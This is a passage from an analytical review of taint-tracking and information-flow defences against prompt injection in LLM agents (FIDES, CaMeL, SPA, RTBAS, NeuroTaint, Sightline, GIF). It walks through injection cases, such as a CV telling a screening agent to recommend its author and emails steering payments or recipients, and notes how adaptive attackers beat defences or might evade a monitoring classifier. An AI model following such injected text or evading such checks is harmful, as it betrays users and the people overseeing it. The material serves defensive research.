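For integrity, FIDES covers the most important implicit flow. If the planner reads an email and then decides to call a tool, FIDES labels the call untrusted even if it contains nothing from the email. An attacker can still influence the planner through data it sees without opening a variable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the text of every message, but the planner can see how many there are, and it picks an empty channel. Anyone who can post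 there could change which channel Alice joins by adding enough messages, and the tool call would still be trusted. Costa and colleagues do not discuss the example in these terms. The harm is small because the attacker can only steer Alice between existing channels.

### CaMeL and SPA

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly than FIDES does. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model processes untrusted data without access to tools. The plan is a program, and the privileged model never sees the values it produces, so an email cannot add a step to the plan. The planner in FIDES chooses each action as it runs and can open a variable despite the consequences.

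A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. An attacker who cannot add a payment may still be able to supply the account number for one the user wanted. CaMeL therefore attaches permissions, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may receive it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, its policies are Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments and then allow or deny it. Such a function can express more than a comparison of two labels can, such as a requirement that an account number come from the company's own records.

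*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) points out that this flexibility makes the protection only as good as the individual policies that developers write. The paper's own system, also called SPA, applies one rule everywhere. A tool may run only if every argument, and every condition that led to the call, is at least as trusted as the tool requires.

SPA can check the conditions because its planner writes the complete plan in a language with only six kinds of step. Before the plan runs, a program gives every step inside an `if` the label of the condition. The payment in the earlier example, which depends on the word "approved" in an email, is therefore untrusted. The program examines both branches, and values created inside a branch cannot leave it. This avoids the problem that Sabelfeld and Myers described for tools that examine only the branch taken. However, more steps become untrusted,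 including some that an attacker could not have used.

Girrens and Wang's main concern is memory. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent stored the invoice as ordinary text, an attacker's account number in it could look like trusted data on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label and a short description that Monday's planner wrote. Tuesday's planner sees the description but not the invoice. When the plan retrieves the account number, it is still labeled untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted arguments rejects it.

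### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Its attacks are instructions hidden in the data that tools return. When Costa and colleagues ran a basic agent with GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES without the checks allowed 21, because the planner could still open variables and continue. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent.

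These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded as successful attacks, including three against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand. In some, the application had blocked the call, and in others the policy allowed the action by design. In a third group, the attack changed only the text of the answer, for example by making the assistant recommend a particular place to visit, which FIDES does not try to prevent. An attack like Barracuda's invoice email, which worked by putting a false item in a summary, would therefore not be counted as a success against FIDES.

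A perfect score is also less surprising because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company that deploys an agent has no such list of future attacks to label fields from. The result shows that the mechanism works when the labels are right, but not how often developers would label fields correctly.

Averaged over the four settings, the checks halved the share of tasks the basic agent completed, from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the checks on, and Costa and colleagues report this eight-percentage-point difference as an 8% improvement. With o1, a reasoning model, the difference grew to 16 points. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, however, FIDES completed only 41%, compared with 73% for the basic agent. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data in variables only made the tasks harder.

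Newer, better models than GPT-4o and o1 have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for FIDES with GPT-5. FIDES completed 57% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 43% for a basic agent under the same checks. The paper's new planner, PRUDENTIA, reached 73%. It uses the same enforcement as FIDES, but the model is also given the labels and policies and has to justify opening a variable. Evidently, poor planning caused some of the lost tasks, rather than the policy itself.

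SPA's stricter rule reduced task completion more. Girrens and Wang tested it with gpt-5.4-nano, a small model, in 949 attack runs. With the label checks off, only four attacks succeeded, because the planner never saw any tool results. Turning the checks on stopped those four but reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Two of the remaining attacks counted as successes were in runs where SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these runs hardly test the delayed attacks that SPA's memory should prevent.

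*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's original result of 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% for an undefended agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports much lower figures with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. It used only the 21 Slack tasks, and CaMeL completed four to six of them with its policies on. The Slack tasks are hard for an agent that follows a fixed plan, because in over 40% of them the next step depends on data the agent has not yet read. Zhou and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system.

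| System and model | Tasks | Completed without policy checks | Completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o (2025) | All four settings | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o (2025) | All four settings | 61% | 50% |
| FIDES, o1 (2025) | All four settings | 78% | 61% |
| FIDES, GPT-5 (February 2026) | All four settings | 79%, with a person approving blocked calls | 57% |
| SPA, gpt-5.4-nano (August 2026) | All four settings | 53% | 29% |
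| CaMeL, four models (2026) | Slack only | 62–81% | 19–29% |

The policies differ between systems, so the table is more reliable for comparing the two percentages within a row than for comparing systems.

The attacks in AgentDojo have also become too weak to show what the policies contribute. Zhou and colleagues found that CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack with every model, even without policies. They therefore simulated the worst case in ELBA. Whenever part of the agent received data containing an attack, they replaced its task with the attacker's text. Between 16% and 42% of the injections then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attempts per model succeeded with them. This is better evidence for labels than the ordinary benchmark scores, because the policies prevented the attacks from succeeding even after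 the attacker's text had become the model's instructions.

### The case for blocking without ranking

These results support an objection to ranking injection risks at all. If an application blocks every consequential call that untrusted data may have influenced, nobody needs to know which values the attacker could have chosen. In the office assistant with four tainted flows, a strict policy would block the reminder, the contract and the payment once the planner had read the email.

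Blocking actions by taint label also has the advantage that an attacker can't change the label by rewording an email, because the label depends on where the email came from. Other defences rely on training models to resist injections or on detecting the injections. Narisetty and colleagues recount a study of twelve such published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

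The history of database security supports the same conclusion. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and the database runs it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, developers solved this problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's input, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Once developers have rewritten a query this way, they don't need to work out what an attacker could have inserted.

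The argument is sound for actions that the policy covers if the labels are correct, but that condition is hard to meet. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that sells tools of this kind, say that every system they surveyed under-specifies how to assign labels. They report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request also marks it as trusted. Few defences outside the model have been tested against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues ran one such test on Progent, which restricts tool calls by name and argument. Their adapted attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack, but Progent does not track labels, and the agent used a small 7-billion-parameter model.

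Someone also has to decide which actions the policy covers. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 tools by hand and left answers to the user unrestricted. Sending money and deleting an email have the same policy. These assignments already form a crude ranking by sink, with actions that need protection above those that do not. Two levels are enough for a strict policy as long as users accept what it blocks.

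### When users have to confirm actions

Because users mind outright refusals, many products ask for permission instead. GitHub Copilot, for instance, can read files in Visual Studio Code without asking, but it asks before other tool calls. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the application only has to ask when a call breaks the policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests in successfully completed AgentDojo tasks. With GPT-5, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed 52 approvals, FIDES needed about 41, and PRUDENTIA about 7.

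With seven requests in 97 tasks, a user could read each one carefully, and ranking them would add little. At the same rate, a company whose agents attempt 10,000 tasks a day would have to answer about 750 requests. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without thinking. They do not measure this effect in their experiments, where they assume that users approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. To focus its staff on the most dangerous requests, the company would have to rank them, and all of them would be in the queue for the same reason, a failed label check.

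PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approval requests partly by letting the user endorse data instead of approving each tool call. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential tool call. The user can approve the ten calls one by one or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email changes its label to trusted, so all ten calls go ahead without further approval.

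One request to endorse an email replaces ten requests to approve individual actions, but it covers much more. A user who approves a payment can see the amount and the recipient, while a user who endorses an email accepts whatever the planner may do after reading it, including anything a hidden instruction tells it to do. The risk depends on which tools are available and which arguments the email could influence, and an untrusted label on the email shows the user neither.

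### When developers grant exceptions

Developers will loosen a policy that they find blocks too much, and the FIDES experiments already include a large exception. The strict rule requires both the request and its arguments to be trusted, but the version that Costa and colleagues used for payments in AgentDojo checks only the request. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from an email, the planner can have the quarantined model extract the account number and pass it to the payment tool in a variable. The payment goes through because the request is trusted, even though whoever wrote the invoice chose the account.

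This requires no hidden instruction, and an attack of that kind could succeed without breaking the policy. SPA would reject the payment because it checks the arguments too. That strictness is also the main reason SPA completes so few tasks. In the single-request test, about 53% of its runs ended when a label check rejected the plan.

A developer who wants something in between has to choose which exceptions are acceptable. Reminders are an easy choice because little can go wrong with them, and ranking by sink is enough to show that. Payments are harder because, as with the two labelled payments earlier, different exceptions can have the same sink and label. One might let an email trigger payment of an invoice already on file, while another lets the email supply the account number and the amount. The developer needs the feasible set to compare them.

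### When there is a backlog to fix

A strict policy also cannot block anything until it is in place. Narisetty and colleagues classify both FIDES and CaMeL as systems that developers cannot simply add to an existing agent. FIDES requires a new planner, and CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent. An organisation with dozens of agents would have to convert them one at a time and decide which to convert first. Switching off the rest in the meantime would be safe, but their owners would rarely want that.

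Converting an agent to enforce taint labels produces a second list, of the tasks that the new checks block. If the checks stop half of the agent's tasks, the team has to decide which of them, if any, to spend time restoring by redesigning the task, adding a confirmation step or granting an exception. Every task on the list failed the same check, so that result doesn't help the team choose among them.

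Ranking by sink would help with both lists. A team could start with the agents that can move money and leave those that only set reminders until last. If twenty agents can all move money, however, the team can't use the sink or the label to decide which to convert first.

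## Can more precise tracking make taint labels useful for ranking?

Many tool calls share a taint label only because the tracking is imprecise. When an agent reads ten emails and uses one, nine of the security team's ten findings are false positives. More precise tracking would remove those nine. It would also help with ranking if few findings remained, or if the label recorded something that distinguished those findings from each other.

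### Why labels spread through an agent

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, so any token in the context may affect any token in the output. In an ordinary program, a tracker can see that the statement `y = x + 5` uses only the variable `x`, but a model's weights contain no such statements. Costa and colleagues therefore give each response the combined labels of everything in the context.

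Suppose an office assistant opens a newsletter about garden furniture, and the user then asks it to book a meeting room. The booking request carries the untrusted label because the newsletter is still in the context. The booking tool's reply inherits the label, as does any note the assistant saves about the meeting. This spread is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state as a label explosion, in which every piece of data is labelled "everything" and tracking the labels no longer has a purpose.

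Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of labels, because an agent that never sees the newsletter stays untainted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much this helps by simulating teams of agents without running a language model. In one experiment, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced a sensitive label. When all messages went through a central orchestrator, the share of calls that ended up labelled was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal layout where agents exchanged only what the task required. Labels spread less in larger teams, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Labels kept spreading even in the ideal layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design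 alone cannot prevent this.

### Removing text that the model does not need

One way to justify a cleaner label is to generate the output again without the untrusted text. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) proposed an early version of this. The model first answers with everything in its context. The method then measures how likely the same answer would be if the context contained only trusted documents. If that likelihood is close enough to the original, the model answers again from the trusted documents alone, and the new answer gets the trusted label.

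The measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability that the model gives to each token of the answer (a geometric average). Lower perplexity means that the model finds the answer more predictable. With C for the full context, C′ for the trusted part and λ for a tolerance that the developer chooses, the condition for dropping the untrusted documents is:

perplexity(answer, given C′) − perplexity(answer, given C) ≤ λ

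Suppose the average probability is 0.80 with all documents and 0.78 without a certain web page. Removing the page raises the perplexity from 1.25 to about 1.28, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows the application to drop it. If the probability fell to 0.50 instead, the perplexity would rise to 2, and the answer would keep the untrusted label.

Siddiqui and colleagues found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets. In agent conversations, their method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. The 85% figure depends on how often the test conversations contained untrusted documents that the model did not need.

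*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tool calls. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the conversation the next action depends on. The system joins their labels and hides everything with a more restrictive label than the combined one. If the resulting tool call breaks the policy, the system prompts the user. One version of the screener is a second language model that lists the relevant parts. Another is a small neural network trained on attention, a measure of which earlier text a model draws on.

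The screener is often wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 37 tasks involving private data, where they knew the correct label for each tool call. The language model found the exact label 70% of the time and the attention network 57.3%, while assuming that every call leaked everything was right 56.7% of the time. These errors make the agent less useful, but they do not let an attack through. If the screener wrongly dismisses an email, the model acts without it. If the screener wrongly keeps an email, the call is labelled untrusted and the policy applies.

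The sender still has a little influence, because the language-model screener reads the email before deciding whether to hide it, and the wording can affect that decision. At worst, the sender chooses between an action the model would take without the email and an action that the policy checks.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it completed 7% to 10% fewer tasks than an undefended agent, although the researchers skipped every call that would have needed the user's approval. It did much worse on the Slack tasks, completing 33% with the attention network and 22% with the language model. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on what it finds, so removing the website would make them impossible.

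Zhong and colleagues give a more everyday example of the same difficulty. A user asks an agent to find a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian sponge cake, and buy any special ingredients. The recipe page has to influence the shopping list, so a correct tracker will label the purchase untrusted whether the page lists coconut or an attacker's overpriced supplement.

### NeuroTaint and the comparison with FIDES

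NeuroTaint looks for influence after the run, without changing the agent's context. Besides the explicit and implicit flows described earlier, Cai and colleagues distinguish a third class, asynchronous provenance reuse, in which the agent saves material in memory and uses it in a later session.

NeuroTaint finds explicit flows by adding a unique marker to incoming text and checking whether the marker reappears in a tool call. It also compares the wording and meaning of the incoming text with those of the tool call, as a whole and in smaller pieces. It saves the labels with the stored data, so the labels are still there when another session retrieves the data.

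If the text comparison finds nothing, NeuroTaint checks for implicit influence by replacing the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found". It then uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call, and reports a flow if not. NeuroTaint does not rerun the task, so the result is only a prediction of what the agent would do.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a flow from source to sink. They compared NeuroTaint's F1 score with that of FIDES. F1 combines precision, the share of reported flows that are real, with recall, the share of real flows that the tool reports.

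| Method | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Reporting a flow in every scenario | 200 | 200 | 0.667 |

The last row, calculated for a tool that always raises the alarm, shows that something is odd about the comparison. A cautious tracker should have similar results, with many false alarms and few misses, but the version of FIDES in this test missed 92 flows and scored lower than the always-alarm tool.

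FIDES reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. The cause looks more like how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks than a weakness of taint labels. Without those four frameworks, its F1 score would be about 0.58. FIDES also found only 17 of the 40 implicit flows, although the system Costa and colleagues describe labels any call the planner makes after reading untrusted text. Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a narrower tool that looks for known paths between sources and sinks.

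The comparison would be only partly fair even with a faithful version of FIDES, because the two systems are built for different tasks. FIDES has to decide before a tool runs, and it accepts false alarms to avoid missing attacks. NeuroTaint has the complete log and does not need to run quickly. The systems are practically tied on two existing benchmarks for judging whether an action was unsafe, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 for both on a subset of ToolEmu.

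The false-alarm results are better evidence of what NeuroTaint adds. In 140 scenarios where the agent used both a source and a sink but no influence passed between them, FIDES reported 94 flows and NeuroTaint reported one. Removing that many false findings would save a security team a lot of work. NeuroTaint did much worse when the source and the tool call only shared a topic, wrongly reporting a flow in all 14 such cases.

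Cai and colleagues passed the 203 reported flows to a second reviewer, a language model that classified each action as safe or unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, 179 were classified as unsafe, all correctly under the benchmark's labels. Because all 179 received the same verdict, a team could tell that they should be blocked but not which to fix first.

NeuroTaint gives each flow a score between 0 and 1 that represents confidence that influence occurred. A copied marker in a calendar reminder scores 1, while a payment that an email triggered indirectly gets whatever confidence value the language model outputs. Sorting by this score could easily rank the reminder above the payment.

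### How Sightline reads a model's attention

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that uses a language model's internal calculations to determine which inputs the model used to produce its output. The paper covers programs that insert these inputs, such as a customer's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt template and send the result to the model.

Most language models pass information between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each token. Sightline adds up the weights that fall on one input. For an input S and a position t where the model is about to produce a token, the reading of one head is:

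m(t, S) = sum of a(t, i) over all tokens i in S

Here, a(t, i) is the weight the head gives token i. If an account number has three tokens with weights 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10, the head's reading of the account number is the sum, 0.35.

Sightline then works as follows:

1. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output, without generating new text.
2. For each head and input, it records the average reading, the highest reading and the input's share of everything the head takes from the prompt. Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, has 1,152 heads, which gives 3,456 numbers per input.
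3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines these numbers into one score.
4. Sightline keeps the input's label if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise removes it.

The third step is necessary because models often attend to text that doesn't affect their output. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt contains a query and a delimiter that separates parts of the text. The model attends to both, but only the query determines its short answer. The classifier, trained on examples where the researchers knew which inputs mattered, scores the query 5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

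To set the threshold, Xu, Li and colleagues choose an acceptable miss rate, α, and collect scores for inputs that did affect an output, one from each family of related code repositories. With 1,000 families and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A flow from a new family then has at most a 10 in 1,001 chance of falling below the threshold, if the new family resembles the others. They prove that a faint signal inside the model cannot rule out an effect, so they rely on a statistical guarantee.

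The main test used four open models and programs from 2,103 repository families that the classifier had not seen in training. At α = 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. The best competing method removed 22.4% to 37.7%. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, whereas asking a commercial language model about a single input took about 13 seconds. Three language models supplied the reference answers by majority vote, and they agreed reasonably well with human reviewers.

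A miss rate averaged over many programs can hide more frequent misses in important cases. In a separate analysis with an overall miss rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of the real flows where the model was most confident in its output. Those outputs include short, definite decisions, such as, quite possibly, a decision to make a payment. Setting a separate threshold for each confidence level kept the miss rate within its limit at every level, and Sightline still removed 42.5% to 61.0% of the false flows at α = 1%.

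Xu, Li and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack. They examined 120 steps with tool calls and allowed a miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed half of the label creep, and a FIDES-style policy would still have blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

This is encouraging for blocking, but 34 calls are too few to show that misses are rare. Even with a true miss rate of 8%, about one in twenty tests of this size would have no misses. AgentDojo is also older than Sightline, so its attacks do not target the classifier. An attacker who knew about Sightline could look for wording that changes the agent's action but gets a low score, and the statistical guarantee would not cover such text. The replay also does not show how many more tasks the agent could have completed with the cleaner labels.

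### What a perfect tracker would leave tied

In the programs that Xu, Li and colleagues examined, only 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output. Out of 1,000 inputs, a version of Sightline that made no mistakes would therefore clear 120 to 140 and leave at least 860 with the same label. Sightline itself, at α = 1%, would correctly clear roughly 50 to 90.

Agents that read widely, such as one that reads ten emails and uses only one, may benefit more from precise tracking. But a team with hundreds of agents would still have hundreds of real flows, and better tracking cannot rank them because a yes-or-no label marks every real flow the same way.

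*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a label leaves out. It examines 9,083 pairs of inputs and outputs from programs that call language models. Depending on the prompt, the model may translate a piece of text, turn it into computer code, or reduce it to a score from 1 to 5 or even a boolean (true or false). The paper sorts these relationships between input and output into 24 categories, and one pair can belong to several.

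They also took a sample of 62 program files that contain a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. For 353 combinations of an input and such an operation, three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could influence the operation through the model's output. The table gives the results for five of the categories:

| What the model does with the input | Pairs, of 9,083 | Could influence a dangerous operation |
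|---|---|---|
| Makes a yes-or-no decision | 348 | 4 of 11 |
| Computes a number | 526 | 7 of 13 |
| Repeats key terms | 3,742 | 55 of 172 |
| Summarises it | 456 | 1 of 43 |
| Writes code from it | 348 | 20 of 21 |

A correct taint label would be "untrusted" in all five rows. The last column is not a reliable danger score, because it partly reflects what each program does with the output and some of the numbers are very small. But a team would still want to know whether an attacker's text becomes code or a yes-or-no answer.

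Xu, Meng and colleagues also tested how well a yes-or-no answer works on this sample. Discarding inputs that the model did not use removed only 41 of the 353 combinations, two of them wrongly. This raised the F1 score to 51.2%, from 47.5% when everything is assumed to matter. Adding a language model that traced the output through the program's code raised the score to 92.3%. This method found 96 of the 110 real cases with two false alarms, which is a good result for detection.

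The 96 findings are still unranked. A team could sort them by sink, but command injection, where an attacker gets the program to run an operating-system command, accounts for 44 of the 110 real cases. In one of those cases, the attacker might be able to write the whole command, while in another they could only choose between two harmless ones.

Precise tracking helps even less with the office assistant's four tainted flows. The email actually determines the reminder, the recipient of the contract, the wording of the summary and the payment, so a perfect tracker would keep all four labels. Even the 24 categories would not separate the reminder from the payment, because both are yes-or-no decisions.

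The categories are more useful for the earlier pair of labelled payments, which have the same sink. Whether to pay an invoice already on file is a yes-or-no decision, while an account number taken from the email is copied text. The team could reasonably rank the payment with the copied account number first.

However, each category describes what happened in one recorded run, and an attacker may be able to cause a different result. For example, a prompt may ask for "yes" or "no" while the program accepts any text the model returns. The recorded answer would then be a yes-or-no decision, although a hidden instruction might get the model to write something else. For ranking, the team needs the feasible set, which includes unlogged outputs that an attacker could have obtained.

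Taint labels could also record amounts instead of yes or no. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input, and *GIF* (2026) computes a score of this kind from a model's internal calculations. Such scores would break most ties, but the order could be badly wrong. A harmless 200-token summary can carry hundreds of bits of information about the email, so it could rank above the decision whether to pay the 10,000-euro invoice, which carries at most one bit.

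## Does influence measured inside a model show what an attacker could make it do?

Researchers can use a language model's internal calculations to measure how strongly each part of a prompt affected an output, which gives much more detail than a taint label. The most rigorous method of this kind is Geometric Information Flow, which Adam Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University introduced in *GIF* in June 2026. GIF measures how an output responds to slight changes in the text the model received, but an attacker can replace that text with something entirely different. GIF scores are therefore not directly comparable to the measures of attacker control from ordinary software, even though both are in bits.

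### How GIF calculates influence

In the paper's main example, a company uses an agent to screen job applicants. The system prompt tells it to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has only two years of JavaScript and some Python, but their CV contains an instruction to recommend them regardless of the criteria, at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the instruction. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 bits to the system prompt and 16 bits to the remaining text.

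GIF calculates influence for one span of the prompt, such as the injected instruction, and one token of the output. The idea is as follows:

1. The model converts every token of the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. GIF holds the embeddings outside the span fixed.
2. It considers small random changes to the embeddings inside the span. A number called τ (tau) sets their variance, and so their typical size.
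3. For each change, the model produces a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. The more this distribution moves, the more information flows from the span to the output.

The exact measure is mutual information. It expresses how much someone who sees only the output token would learn, on average, about the random change to the input:

information = H(average distribution) − average H(distribution after each change)

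H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. Suppose half the changes make the model certain to write "hire" and the other half "reject". The average distribution is then 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate distribution has an entropy of 0, so the span carries 1 bit. If the model is equally likely to write either word after every change, both terms are 1 bit and the span carries 0 bits.

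Calculating the average over all possible changes would take far too long for a large model. Štorek and colleagues therefore use an approximation for small changes, based on a matrix M. It combines two things: how a change in the embeddings shifts the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, and how a shift in the scores alters the probabilities. The result is an upper bound:

information ≤ ½ log det(I + τM), plus an error that shrinks faster than τ

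I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and det is the determinant. The formula is simpler than it looks, because M can be broken down into independent directions in which the embeddings can change. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how strongly the output responds in each direction, then:

½ log det(I + τM) = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

If a span had three directions with τλ equal to 15, 3 and 0, the base-2 logarithms of 1 + τλ would be 4, 2 and 0, and the score would be 3 bits. The third direction adds nothing because the output does not respond to it.

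Štorek and colleagues proved the bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The bound guarantees that GIF does not underestimate the flow from very small changes, but it does not limit the error for a change of any particular size.

Even calculating M in full takes too much computation, so the software estimates the sum of the λ values from a few random directions. This preserves the order of the input tokens much better than the size of their scores. In a test on 150 output tokens from AgentDojo at a moderate setting, the estimated order had a correlation of 0.986 with the exact order, but the scores were off by about 41% overall. The setting that used the most computation reduced this error only to 36%.

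### What GIF is good at

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on logs from six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, using AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, MSB and AgentDAM. MSB tests injection attacks on agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. AgentDAM tests whether agents leak private information while using websites.

For each action, GIF ranked the input tokens by influence. The researchers then calculated what share of the top 5 to 50 tokens belonged to the injected instruction or the private data, and checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent had broken the rules. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run that broke the rules has a higher share than a randomly chosen run that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Each cell shows the result for the top 5 tokens, followed by the result for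 the top 50.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.75–0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Simple gradient method | 0.73–0.90 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.61–0.74 |
| RTBAS (attention) | 0.56–0.84 | 0.53–0.76 | 0.54–0.57 |

GIF clearly beats the attention method from RTBAS, but it is barely better than the simple gradient method, which uses only the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the token the model chose. The average difference between GIF and the simple gradient method never exceeds three percentage points, so most of the benefit seems to come from using gradients rather than from the more elaborate theory.

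The paper's abstract describes GIF's recall as near-perfect. The main results for GIF on its own are AUROC values like those in the table, which suggest that a threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack would also flag many harmless runs. The researchers also calculated the scores using their knowledge of which tokens were malicious, and a company monitoring its own agent would not know this.

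In a second experiment, closer to practical use, a language model decided whether to allow each action after reading either the full log or a short extract with the one to three spans that GIF had ranked highest. Reviewers scored between 0.97 and 1.22 times as high with the extracts as with the full logs. The small model Qwen 3 8B benefited most, and its F1 score rose by 9% to 12%. With three spans, it matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than one eighty-first of the cost. The extracts also reduced the number of tokens that the reviewers processed by 59% to 73% on these two benchmarks, but by only about a fifth on AgentDAM, where the logs were already short.

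On samples from the three benchmarks, GIF had an average AUROC of 0.87 and cost about $16, while using GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting to identify the influential tokens had an average AUROC of 0.78 and cost about $148.

GIF needs access to a model's weights, which companies with closed models do not provide. Štorek and colleagues therefore tried using a different model for the analysis. They used Qwen 3 0.6B to calculate influence in AgentDojo logs from Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B, which are up to 200 times larger. The F1 scores changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, so this approach is useful for analysing logs from closed models. The result also shows that GIF can explain a recorded output without any information about how the original model would respond to a different email. This is convenient for an investigation, but a team would need that information to measure attacker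 control.

GIF can reveal attacks that a benchmark overlooks. In one AgentDojo run, an injected instruction told the agent to send the text of a particular email to an attacker's address. The agent sent the attacker details of a calendar event instead, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injected instruction, whereas RTBAS attributed the address mainly to neutral text. A security team investigating the incident would want to know that the attacker had chosen the recipient.

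### Why a decisive email can score almost zero

GIF measures influence only near a fixed prompt, and Štorek and colleagues explicitly do not ask how the model would behave under arbitrary changes to that prompt. An attacker also can't make the small changes they consider, because an embedding slightly different from that of the word "invoice" usually corresponds to no word. An attacker can, however, delete the word and write a new paragraph.

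The difference would matter less if text that strongly affected an output always had a high local score. Xu and colleagues, who developed the attention-based tracker Sightline, proved that it does not. Their counterexample is a tiny model with one input number, u, and two possible output tokens, which we can call "pay" and "decline". The model gives "pay" a score of βu and "decline" a score of 0, where β determines how sharply it reacts to the input. It follows that:

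p = probability of "pay" = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

influence = β² × p × (1 − p)

The second line is the matrix M for this model, which has only one entry. With β = 20, the results are:

| Input u | Probability of "pay" | Influence | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000082 | Pay |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 | Tie |
| −1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000082 | Decline |

When the agent receives u = 1, the measured influence is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, even though changing u to −1 would reverse the decision. At u = 0, the influence is about 120 million times higher. The model and the sender's options are the same in all three rows. With τ = 0.01, the GIF formula gives half a bit at u = 0 and about six billionths of a bit at u = 1.

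The factor 1 − p causes this. When u = 1, "pay" leads by 20 points, and a small change that cuts the lead to 19 lowers its probability only from 0.999999998 to 0.999999994. The decision is so far from flipping that small changes barely affect the model's output, but a large change still flips it easily.

Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of possible tokens. If p_max is the probability of the most likely token, the influence is at most 2(1 − p_max) multiplied by a term for how strongly the input moves the scores. This limit approaches zero as the model becomes certain, unless the scores become correspondingly more sensitive to the input.

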